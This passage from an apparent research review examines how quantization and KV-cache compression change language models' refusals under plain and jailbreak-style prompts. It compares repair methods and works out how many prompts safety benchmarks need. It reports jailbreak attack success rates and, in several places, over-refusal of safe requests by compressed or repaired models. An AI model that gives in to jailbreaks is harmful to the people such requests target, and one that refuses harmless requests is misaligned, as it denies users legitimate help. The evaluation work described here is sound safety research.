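| Harmful, jailbreak style (used to set the rise) | 45.0% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
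| Harmful, plain | 6.4% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Benign, jailbreak style | 90.5% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Safe, plain | 82.8% | 75.2% | 83.2% |

The prediction works well for plain harmful requests and for benign requests in jailbreak style. It fails for plain safe requests, where refusals were predicted to rise by almost 8 points but hardly changed. It also fails under the forced start, where a rise of this size should have lowered compliance by at least 3 or 4 points, but the observed change was zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, compliance rose under the forced start and fell slightly on jailbreak prompts, so no single change in margins could fit both estimates.

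Severe compression breaks the model in a different way. In the KV cache tests by Xu and colleagues, seven models did not lose many refusals until 2 bits. Before compression, these models refused AdvBench requests 26 to 44 points more often than HarmBench requests. At 2 bits, the two rates were within about 11 points of each other in every model, and nearly equal in three. An equal drop in all margins can't explain this, because the drop would have to be much larger on AdvBench than on HarmBench. The results look more like extreme shrinkage, in which the model stops distinguishing requests it used to refuse firmly from those it barely refused.

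Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe a similar break in general performance in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*. In the milder failure, the model's computation keeps its usual pattern, but accumulated errors degrade the result. In the more severe one, typical of 2-bit quantization, the computation breaks down. A margin model could reasonably describe the milder failure. In the severe one, safety may well drop across all harms at once, because the whole model is failing and not only a shared mechanism for refusal.

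The margin model could still hold for milder compression if margins changed differently for each jailbreak style, which would be compatible with Kaya's experiments on altered rounding errors. But this version of the model would fit almost any result, and a tester would have to measure each style to learn how its margins change.

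## Does a repair fitted to some harms protect against others?

If a repair fitted to one set of harmful requests also restores refusals for other harms, languages and jailbreaks, compression probably damaged those refusals together. Published repairs often carry over from one set of plain harmful requests to another, but their main results don't cover jailbreak prompts or kinds of harm deliberately left out of the fitting data.

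A repair fitted to some harms may also protect against others because it restores some of the model's precision, which should help with every request even if rounding damaged each refusal separately. Or it may make the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

Researchers have proposed several repairs for quantized models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* keeps the most sensitive weights at 16 bits. Xu and colleagues change how the KV cache is rounded, and *Q-resafe* retrains part of the quantized model. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the quantization settings, and *MOMAT* puts a filter in front of the model.

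| Repair | Fitting data | Safety tests | New in the tests | Refusal of safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Weight Protection | 128 AdvBench examples, plus ordinary text and stereotype data | Do-Not-Answer, HEx-PHI, MultiJail, SafetyBench | Datasets, Korean and Arabic, sampling settings | Not tested |
| Q-realign | 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts | AdvBench | Dataset | Not tested |
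| KV cache correction | 63 prompts to find the weak layers, 20 of them to choose the fix | AdvBench | Prompts | Tested before repair |
| Q-resafe | Ordinary conversations, or small sets based on AdvBench | AdvBench | Harmful requests, if fitted on ordinary conversations | Not tested |
| MOMAT | Generated harmful and harmless examples | AdvBench, Malicious Instruct | Datasets, but not categories | Tested before and after |

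### Refusals that return without harmful training data

Q-resafe gives the strongest sign that the safety loss is shared across kinds of harm. It sends each prompt to both the original and the quantized model and treats the original's reply as the better one. Direct preference optimization then moves the quantized model towards the original's replies. The method changes only the 60% of weights that score as most important to safety, and rounds the changes to the quantized model's precision.

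The researchers fitted this repair on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. A 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B Chat complied with 42.2% of AdvBench requests before the repair and 1.8% after it, close to the original model's 0.3%. The conversations were not about particular harms, so the repair probably restored something that supports refusals in general. It needed broad changes to do this, since compliance was still 13.9% when the researchers changed only a fifth of the weights.

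But rounding probably didn't cause most of this damage. The build appears to have been made with QLoRA, which trains the model further during compression, and the 8-bit QLoRA build complied almost as often (41.7%). Further training can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. The result is therefore better evidence that refusals return together after being lost through training than after being lost through rounding.

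The repair was less complete when the fitting data encouraged compliance. With ten such examples based on AdvBench, Llama's compliance ended 13.3 points above the original model's, compared with a rise of up to 82.6 points without the repair.

Tan and colleagues use quantization to repair models that fine-tuning has damaged. For each layer of the undamaged model, they train a simple classifier to separate the activations for harmful prompts from those for harmless ones. They then tune the scaling and clipping used in quantization to keep harmless activations close to their previous values and push harmful ones further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

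Tan and colleagues took their harmful calibration prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. They fine-tuned three models on data that was 10% harmful and then tested them on part of AdvBench. The repair, applied at 8 bits, cut the rate of harmful replies from 44.2% to 8.7% in Llama-2-7B Chat, from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma-2-9B. The repair carries over to a new set of prompts, but Tan and colleagues did not separate the two datasets by kind of harm, so AdvBench may contain few harms that the calibration prompts lacked.

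### From English to Korean and Arabic

Critical Weight Protection includes the only test in new languages. It gives each weight *w* the safety score

*S*(*w*) = *I*_safe(*w*) − β × *I*_gen(*w*).

*I*_safe is the average squared gradient of the loss on the AdvBench examples, which measures how strongly that loss responds to the weight. *I*_gen is the same quantity for ordinary instructions, and β is 1 in the main tests. A weight with an *I*_safe of 5 and an *I*_gen of 2 scores 3, while one with 9 and 8 scores 1. The first therefore ranks higher, although the second affects the safety loss more. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

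The next table shows how much safety the models lost without this protection. It gives the rise in harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI and the fall in safe replies on MultiJail, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the build became safer.

| Build | Do-Not-Answer | HEx-PHI | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, Korean | MultiJail, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, AWQ | 2.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
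| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | 2.9 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | −0.1 | −0.7 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 0.6 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 9.1 |

On SafetyBench, accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points in five of these builds. In the GPTQ build of Llama, it fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, even though that build's results on Do-Not-Answer hardly changed.

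Invalid replies, meaning unintelligible or irrelevant ones, explain all of Llama's loss in Korean and Arabic, where the losses look worse than in English. Under AWQ, Llama's unsafe Arabic replies fell from 21.4% to 11.1%, while its invalid ones rose from 46.0% to 63.8%. But Gemma and Qwen became somewhat more harmful. Under GPTQ, unsafe Korean replies rose by 5.7 points in Gemma and 3.2 in Qwen.

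The following table shows the percentage of safe MultiJail replies from the original, the AWQ build and the protected AWQ build, in that order.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 92.9 / 93.7 / 92.5 | 50.9 / 45.3 / 54.5 | 57.1 / 56.0 / 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3 / 80.6 / 90.3 | 15.2 / 9.6 / 66.1 | 31.9 / 24.7 / 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1 / 87.7 / 88.6 | 81.3 / 80.2 / 90.1 | 81.4 / 77.6 / 89.1 |

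A method chosen with English prompts thus seems to help in two other languages. But the Llama results are better than a repair alone could produce. The protected weights are identical to the original model's, so protecting them can explain at most a return to the original's 31.9% safe replies in Arabic, not a rise to 89.1%. Either rounding the other 40% of the weights changed the model's behaviour, or the two tests differed in some way. Only 21.4% of the original's replies were unsafe, so at least 35 of the 57 points gained must come from replies that had been invalid.

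On the English tests, there was little lost safety to repair. Llama's attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 9.7% originally, 9.0% under AWQ and 7.3% with protection. The test uses the worst of 49 replies generated with different sampling settings, and one percentage point represents only three prompts. When the researchers used Q-resafe's scoring rule to choose which weights to protect, the rate was 8.3%. They did not test whether keeping a random 60% of the weights would have worked as well for safety.

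### More precision for every request

Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 gives an average of 11.2 bits per weight, so the model shrinks by only 30%, compared with 75% for a fully 4-bit model. That much extra precision could restore refusals of every kind, whether or not they share a mechanism.

Q-resafe also has a version that keeps safety-critical weights at 16 bits and does no training. The researchers tested it under six sampling settings that make harmful replies more likely. On average, Llama-2-7B Chat complied with 24.6% of requests originally, 36.4% under 4-bit AWQ and 25.0% after the repair. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 9.7%, 15.9% and 10.3%. A real restoration should bring compliance back almost exactly to the original rate, as happened here, but the added precision could also produce this result.

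The KV cache correction raises the same problem. It targets the coarse rounding that a few outlier channels force on the rest of a layer when all of them share one scale. Xu and colleagues find the layer where rounding breaks the most refusals, then measure how much it helps to give every channel its own scale:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with a shared scale).

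In Mistral-7B, a shared scale at the critical layer broke 34.2% of refusals. Giving each channel its own scale would reduce that by 76.9% (the per-channel reduction, or PCR), to about 8%. A high PCR favours giving each group of 64 channels its own scale, while a lower one favours keeping some layers at 16 bits.

Of the 20 prompts used to calculate PCR, 19 are plain harmful requests and one asks for private information. The search for weak layers uses all 63 hand-written prompts, 23 of which are jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of the original model's AdvBench refusals that turned into compliance.

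| Model | Cache precision | Fix | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | Groups of 64 | 91.8 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 bits | Groups of 64 | 46.2 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | Groups of 64 | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8 | 6.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 bits | Groups of 64 | 19.9 | 5.4 |
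| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | Groups of 64 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 bits | Groups of 64 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

The choice of fix matters. In Qwen, using groups of 64 left 88.2% of refusals broken, and protecting two layers chosen by their attention patterns left 88.9%. Xu and colleagues report that PCR identified the right fix for all nine of their main models on 200 new AdvBench prompts, and that the procedure recovered 97.2% of the lost refusals in a model from a family they had not studied. However, the reported repair for Yi-1.5-9B departs from their stated rule, using groups of 64 alone even though the rule combines both fixes at the model's PCR of 50%.

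Harmful prompts are used only to choose the fix. The fix then reduces rounding error for every input, so it should carry over to new harms even if compression had damaged the protection against each harm separately. In Qwen, perplexity with the unrepaired 4-bit cache was about 45,000, so the damage extended far beyond refusals. In Mistral-7B, compression had added almost as many refusals as it removed, so the repair mostly kept individual replies from changing.

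### Does the repaired model just refuse more?

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the measure in the last table. This is a concern for KV caches because, without repair, Qwen's 4-bit cache made it refuse 97.2% of safe XSTest requests, up from 4.8%. The main recovery results don't include XSTest, so they don't show whether repair eliminated these false refusals.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a repaired model does not simply refuse everything. Xu and colleagues also tested KIVI, an existing cache method that uses separate scales for each key channel. At 2 bits, Gemma-2-9B refused 96.1% of AdvBench requests with KIVI and 8.1% with simple rounding, compared with 99.0% before compression. The repaired model did not refuse more often than the original, but the original already refused almost every AdvBench request, so there was little room for an increase.

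Critical Weight Protection and Q-resafe both use AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. Llama-3.1-8B won 74.4% of these comparisons with Critical Weight Protection, 72.1% with AWQ, and 66.8% in its original form. A model that refused most requests would do badly on this test, but one that answered ordinary instructions and refused safe requests that sound dangerous could still do well. Refusing such requests is the more likely side effect of training on harmful prompts.

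Q-realign carries a similar risk because it is designed to separate the activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Tan and colleagues test accuracy on general knowledge, sentiment and mathematics, which would not reveal unnecessary refusals of sensitive questions. When they calibrated on harmful prompts alone, the model very rarely gave harmful replies, but only because its text had become incoherent.

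Of these studies, only MOMAT measures false refusals both before and after its defence. A small separate model converts each prompt into a list of numbers and compares it with stored harmful and harmless examples, grouped by topic. A classifier then blocks the prompt or passes it to the quantized model. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 32.5% to zero for Llama-2-7B and from 68.2% to zero for Mistral-7B. On Malicious Instruct, the rates fell to zero from 28.0% and 67.5%, respectively. False refusal rates, which ranged from 12.7% to 17.0%, did not change.

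The harmless test prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones, which makes this a demanding check. But GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and a language model also generated the filter's examples, so prompts from real users might be harder to classify. The harmful test categories also match the topics in the filter's collection. Because the filter never changes the quantized model, we can't infer from its success whether compression damaged refusals of different kinds of harm together.

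## How broad must a safety test be before its result generalises?

A safety test has to vary everything its conclusion covers. To support a claim about jailbreaks in general, it must include several jailbreak styles, however many prompts it has in any one style. It also needs roughly 470 prompts for each claim about a change of 5 percentage points, far more than most benchmarks have in a single category of harm.

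### What more prompts can't fix

An audit of a compressed model samples harm categories, prompts within each category, jailbreak styles, languages, builds, random seeds and judges. Adding prompts reduces only the error that comes from the choice of prompts.

Suppose a tester wants to know a build's average shift over all jailbreak styles, and tests *S* styles with *n* prompts each. The squared standard error of the result is about

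τ²/*S* + *v*/(*S* × *n*).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true shift across jailbreak styles, and *v* is the variance of the change on one prompt. If 15% of labels change after compression, *v* is about 0.15, or 1,500 in squared percentage points. The gaps Kaya found between forced starts and jailbreak prompts suggest a τ of about 6 points, after subtracting the variation expected by chance. This estimate is rough because it comes from only three builds and two settings, and the settings also used different requests.

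| Styles | Prompts per style | Total prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 125 | 1,000 | 2.4 |

Increasing the number of prompts in one style from 1,000 to 10,000 barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 over eight styles cuts it by more than half. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats the tested styles as a random sample from a fixed population, and people keep inventing new styles.

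The same reasoning applies to builds and languages. When Kaya applied six random versions of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the change in its compliance with jailbreaks varied with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so one build is weak evidence for a claim about "4-bit Llama". An English-only test would have missed the 5.7-point rise in unsafe Korean replies from the GPTQ build of Gemma-7B.

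More prompts don't correct a judge's errors either. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, chose a judge for an early version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark that passed 17.1% of harmful replies as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe ones. With those error rates, a true shift of 5 points appears as 2.7 points, however many prompts the tester uses. A test sampled from ordinary categories can also miss behaviour deliberately planted in a model.

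### How many prompts does one claim need?

If a build refuses all ten requests in a category, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, ten refusals in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Lowering this upper bound to 5% takes 59 refusals without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. These bounds assume that the requests are a random sample of the category and that the judge misses no failures.

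*SORRY-Bench* (2024) reports that in 41 of its 44 categories, at least one of the more than 50 models tested refused every request. Each category has only ten requests, so a model that would fulfil one in four requests of that kind could still refuse all ten by chance.

Detecting a shift takes more prompts. The usual method is McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts whose label differs between the original and the build. It asks whether changes from refusal to compliance outnumber changes in the other direction by more than coin tosses would. If a share ψ of labels changes and the true shift is *d*, the number of prompts needed is about

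*n* = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − *d*²))² / *d*².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a 5-point shift with 15% of labels changing, *n* is about 470. A tester would then expect about 47 labels to change towards compliance and 23 towards refusal. If only 8% of labels change, 250 prompts are enough.

Under the same assumptions, a test with 100 prompts can reliably detect only shifts of about 11 points or more. With 220 prompts, the minimum is about 7 points. Kaya's first set of 150 prompts was too small to be conclusive. On that set, adding the rounding error to the 16-bit weights of Qwen2.5-3B seemed to raise compliance by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the real 4-bit build, but the interval for the difference ran from −9.3 to +1.3. On all 562 prompts, the rounding error raised compliance by 4.8 points and the real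 build by 6.2.

A test that finds no shift in compliance doesn't prove that there is none. To show that compliance stayed within 5 percentage points of the original model's, a tester needs the whole 90% interval for the change to lie between −5 and +5. If 15% of labels change but there is no true shift, the tester needs about 510 prompts for an 80% chance of showing this.

Testing for transfer takes even more prompts, because it compares two shifts and their errors add up. For example, detecting a 5-point difference between the shifts for cybercrime and hate speech takes about 940 prompts in each category, twice as many as detecting a 5-point shift in one category alone.

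### What current benchmarks can detect

The current version of SORRY-Bench, described in the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025), has 440 plain requests, ten in each of 44 categories. Its maintainers removed a 45th category, impersonation, because its definition was ambiguous and most models complied with its requests. They also rewrote every request in 20 ways, including role play, persuasion, misspellings, ciphers and translation into five languages. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, are smaller and supply plain requests that testers combine with attacks.

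AILuminate, from MLCommons, is much larger. Its safety benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts per language, in twelve hazard categories. The first version of its jailbreak benchmark, 0.5, used 1,200 of the practice prompts and two families of attack, templates and encodings. Version 1.0 covers eleven categories.

The table shows what each benchmark can establish about one category from plain requests alone, again assuming that 15% of labels change.

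| Benchmark | Categories | Plain requests per category | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures | Smallest shift it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, 2025/03 | 44 | 10 | 26% | none |
| JailbreakBench | 10 | 10 | 26% | none |
| HarmBench, text requests | 7 | 57 on average | 5% | 14 points |
| AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5 | 12 | 100 | 3% | 11 points |
| AILuminate Safety v1.0, private test | 12 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 points |

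SORRY-Bench and JailbreakBench have ten requests per category. With so few, McNemar's test reaches significance only if at least six labels change in one direction and at most one changes in the other. Their category scores can therefore reveal a collapse in safety but not a change of ordinary size. HarmBench's average weights kinds of harm unevenly, because 100 of its 400 text requests concern copyright.

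SORRY-Bench has 210 prompts per category, counting rewritten versions, but versions of the same request are not independent tests. If the changes in results for two versions of the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the 210 prompts would give as much information about the category as 19 independent ones. Kaya allowed for this by treating all versions of a request as one cluster when calculating intervals.

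AILuminate is large, but its grades are coarse. MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference system, and "Good" covers anything from 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating replies as the reference. A compressed model could therefore produce almost three times as many violating replies as its original and keep the same grade. To measure the effect of compression, a tester needs to compare the compressed model's underlying violation rate with the original's.

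A larger test doesn't make up for requests that the model has already seen or that never called for a refusal, as with AdvBench's ceiling and the diluted prompts that led to OpenSafetyMini. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trains models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, found 37 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests in its training data and reported results on the other 403. Anyone who repairs a compressed model with public safety data needs to check for the same overlap.

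### Refusals that change from one run to the next

Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ), using six temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Six language models jointly judged about 322,000 replies from 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature.

At 4 bits, the attack success rate fell or stayed the same in seven of the nine models. It rose most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature had a larger effect on consistency. At temperature 1, up to 53.0% of decisions flipped in vulnerable models, even where the average success rate changed only modestly.

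Prasad and Pal also checked whether quantization and high temperature make each other's effects worse. Their index of the combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where a positive value means the combination does more damage than the two separate effects added together. A tester can therefore usually study the two separately without missing a large joint effect on the average rate. This conclusion covers standard GPTQ and AWQ builds and may not hold for more severe compression.

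Uncompressed models are inconsistent too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to each of four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, the replies to 18% to 28% of the requests varied between "refuse", "partial" and "comply" across the 20 runs. The average across models was 24.9%, which fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial replies as refusals.

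These percentages are not directly comparable with the 53.0%, because the flip rate rises with the number of replies per request. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the chance of getting both compliance and refusal is 41% with five replies and 88% with 20.

Some of Larsen's flips came from the software and the judge. At temperature 0, all five replies to a request should be identical, but for Qwen2.5-7B they were identical on only 17.6% of requests, probably because of small differences in how graphics chips add numbers. Even when all five replies matched, the judge gave them mixed labels in 9 of 154 cases. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures the same kind of variation from changes of engine, restarts, batching and low-level code. A tester who runs the original model in one program and the compressed model in another could mistake this variation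 for an effect of compression.

### Is it better to repeat prompts or add new ones?

Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. This advice suits a tester who needs the right label for each prompt. Estimating the average compliance rate takes fewer replies, because one per prompt gives an unbiased estimate.

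We can compare adding prompts with repeating them by using Kaya's disagreement rates for Qwen2.5-3B under random sampling, which were 15.1% between two runs of the original and 18.1% between the original and the 4-bit build. If the build is as random as the original, the variance of the change on one prompt is about 0.03 + 0.15/*k*, where *k* is the number of replies per prompt from each model. Detecting a 5-point shift then takes about 570 prompts with one reply each, or 190 prompts with five replies each. Repeating prompts therefore requires two thirds fewer prompts but raises the number of replies per model from 570 to 950. This is worth doing when good prompts are scarce, as in a category with only ten prompts.

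Sampling several replies to each request is also the only way to learn what a persistent user could obtain. In Larsen's data, at least one of the 20 replies complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. For half of those 454, a user would expect to need no more than two attempts. Repeated attempts can also turn a small shift into a larger one. If compression raises the chance of compliance from 2% to 4% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from 18% to 34%.

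Changing the jailbreak wrapper on each attempt has a similar effect. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that different wrappers succeed on different prompts, so cumulative success keeps rising as testers try more of them. Testers must give the compressed build and its original the same number of attempts, or the comparison will reflect the difference in attempts.

The effect of temperature varies by model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral-based ones. Larsen found the lowest compliance at temperature 1, possibly because the replies were less coherent. The safest choice is to test at the temperature users will have.

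### Cutting the cost

A full test covers twelve harm categories, each with plain requests and the eight main jailbreak styles, which makes 108 cells. At 470 prompts per cell, it needs about 51,000 prompts for each build. For comparison, MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 test prompts in the whole AILuminate family.

A crossed design needs far fewer prompts because each one counts twice, once for its category and once for its style. With 45 prompts for each pairing of category and style, the total is 4,860, which gives 540 prompts per style and 405 per category. Within a single pairing, however, the test can detect only shifts of about 16 points or more, so it could miss a moderate loss confined to, say, privacy requests under role play.

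Testing many cells also produces false alarms. If compression changed nothing, about five of 108 tests at the 5% level would still show a shift. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the number of prompts needed per cell from 470 to about 1,130. Kaya used Holm's method, which applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. Testing the nine ways of asking as a group, before looking at any cell, keeps the correction small. With 540 prompts for each way of asking, the test can still detect a shift of about 6 points.

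The crossed design can serve as a first screen. The tester could flag every cell where compliance rises by more than one standard error, which is 5.8 points with 45 prompts, and retest those cells with 470 new prompts each. Chance alone would flag about 17 of the 108 cells, and retesting those would bring the total to about 13,000 prompts, a quarter of the number needed to test every cell with 470. The screen would catch a true 12-point rise about 85% of the time, but a 6-point rise only about half the time.

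The second stage needs new prompts because when a cell stands out in a small sample, part of its shift is usually due to luck. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B seemed to become more compliant by about as much as Llama-3.2-3B became less compliant. On 400 new prompts, the rise for Qwen3-4B was only 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction, while the fall for Llama-3.2-3B replicated. A first screen can be quick, since Xu and colleagues report that their audit for cache quantization takes 35 minutes.

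A multilevel model pools the cells by estimating them together and pulling each estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for cells with few prompts. Suppose the average shift is 2 points, true cell shifts vary around it with a standard deviation of 3, and one cell shows a shift of 12. The model would estimate that cell's true shift at about 4 points if it had 45 prompts, and about 9 if it had 470. Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they can hide a cell whose true shift is large.

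Some statistical models also assume that a safety loss transfers, so they can't test whether it does. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page analyses 7,200 human-labelled replies with a Rasch model, *p* = σ(θ − *z* + *c*), where σ is the logistic curve, θ depends on the language model, *z* on the prompt and *c* on the style. Each style has the same *c* for every language model. If we entered a compressed build and its original as two language models, the analysis would assume full transfer, because their odds of compliance would have to differ by the same factor in every category and style. To test transfer, the analysis needs an extra term for each combination of build and style and for each combination of build and category.

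**Testing near the refusal boundary.** Most prompts in a typical test never change label after compression, so a tester could leave many of them out. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* studies models that choose between options. One original model was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 90% of the changes under Q4_K_M and 86% under NVFP4. Weakly held refusals also seem to break first, but no one has measured how many prompts a refusal test could leave out.

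Suppose all changes fall on the fifth of prompts nearest the boundary between refusal and compliance, where a quarter of the labels change and compliance rises by 10 points. Over the whole set, compliance then rises by only 2 points, and detecting that takes about 980 prompts. Testing only prompts near the boundary would take about 200. The tester has to find these prompts first, but can do so once with the original model and reuse them for every compressed build.

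This shortcut has several traps:

- The shift near the boundary overstates the shift over all requests, so the tester has to scale it down by the share of requests that lie there.
- A set made up only of requests that the original refused in one run is biased towards finding a loss, because labels can change only towards compliance. The tester should choose requests from separate runs and include some that the original narrowly answers.
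- Ambiguous topics can crowd out the others. Larsen found 89% of copyright requests unstable and none of the 15 about self-harm, so the selection has to happen within each category.
- Firm decisions sometimes change as well. The NVFP4 build changed 11 of the 18,125 answers on which the original was at least 90% confident.

The number of decisions near the boundary also predicts how many decisions will change better than it predicts how much harm results. In *The Vulnerability Window*, 4-bit rounding changed 6.4% of the decisions that Qwen2.5-7B made as a judge, but 94 changes went one way and 96 the other, so its accuracy barely changed.

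### What developers and publishers report

There are few published safety results for compressed models. Kaya says people usually check only a 4-bit copy's capability, but doesn't count how many publishers report more. Reflection AI's summary for its Beam model gives a refusal rate without breaking it down by format, so a buyer of the 4-bit version would have to measure that version's rate themselves.

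General guidance on safety reporting sets a higher standard than this practice. Goel and colleagues list the records an auditor should be able to see, including the benchmark version, the hardware and software, a log of prompts and replies, and results for each hazard with and without jailbreaks. They also call for a new evaluation whenever the model changes. Their list omits the quantization method and bit width, which a report on a compressed model would also need. MLCommons (2026) argues that ad hoc jailbreak tests are hard to defend and that testers should choose attacks from a fixed taxonomy.

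Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, recommends publishing attack success rates by family of attack at every release, and manually reviewing any model whose results differ by more than 15 points between test regimes. That threshold is too coarse for compression, because it would miss both the 10.3-point gap between settings in Kaya's default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B and the 11.9-point gap in the MXFP4 build of the same model.

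Even a full set of rates describes average behaviour, but an attacker needs only one method that works. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead compares four leading models by how much it would cost to jailbreak each reliably. Publishers could report this cost for a compressed model and its original.

### A minimum design

This test uses the crossed design above. The original model and the compressed build answer the same prompts in the same software, at the temperature that will be set for users. For optimised attacks, the tester repeats the search on the build instead of reusing the prompts found for the original.

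| Part of the test | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| 540 plain requests that call for a refusal, 45 in each of 12 categories | Average compliance with plain requests stayed within 5 points of the original's, or moved by about 5 points or more |
| The same requests in eight jailbreak styles | Compliance changed by about 6 points or more under a particular tested style |
| Each category's total over all nine ways of asking | A category changed by about 7 points or more on average, or a larger amount if the versions of a request tend to change together |
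| 470 new prompts for each cell that the screen flags | The build changed in that category under that style |
| An 8-bit build, and a second run of the original | The change is larger than trivial differences in weights or software produce |
| Several hundred harmless requests, some in jailbreak style | The build became better or worse at recognising harm, and didn't just refuse more or less of everything |
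| Human labels for a sample of replies | The size of the shift, and not only its direction |
| Five replies per prompt on a subset | What a user who keeps trying could obtain |

People need to label some pairs of replies that the judge labelled the same, because a judge that undercounts harm will miss some changes. Kaya labelled every pair that the judge had labelled differently, plus 25 pairs that it had labelled harmful in both builds and 25 that it had labelled safe in both. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 25 pairs labelled safe in both stood for 393 prompts, so a single change found among those 25 moved the estimate by 2.8 points, which helps explain the wide interval for the human-labelled shift. Labelling 100 pairs from that group would reduce the effect of each such change to 0.7 points.

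If this build passed every part of the test, the tester could say that it refuses about as reliably as its original across these twelve harm categories and eight jailbreak styles, in the software and language tested. Another build of the same model would need the whole comparison again, although the tester could reuse the prompts and the original's replies.
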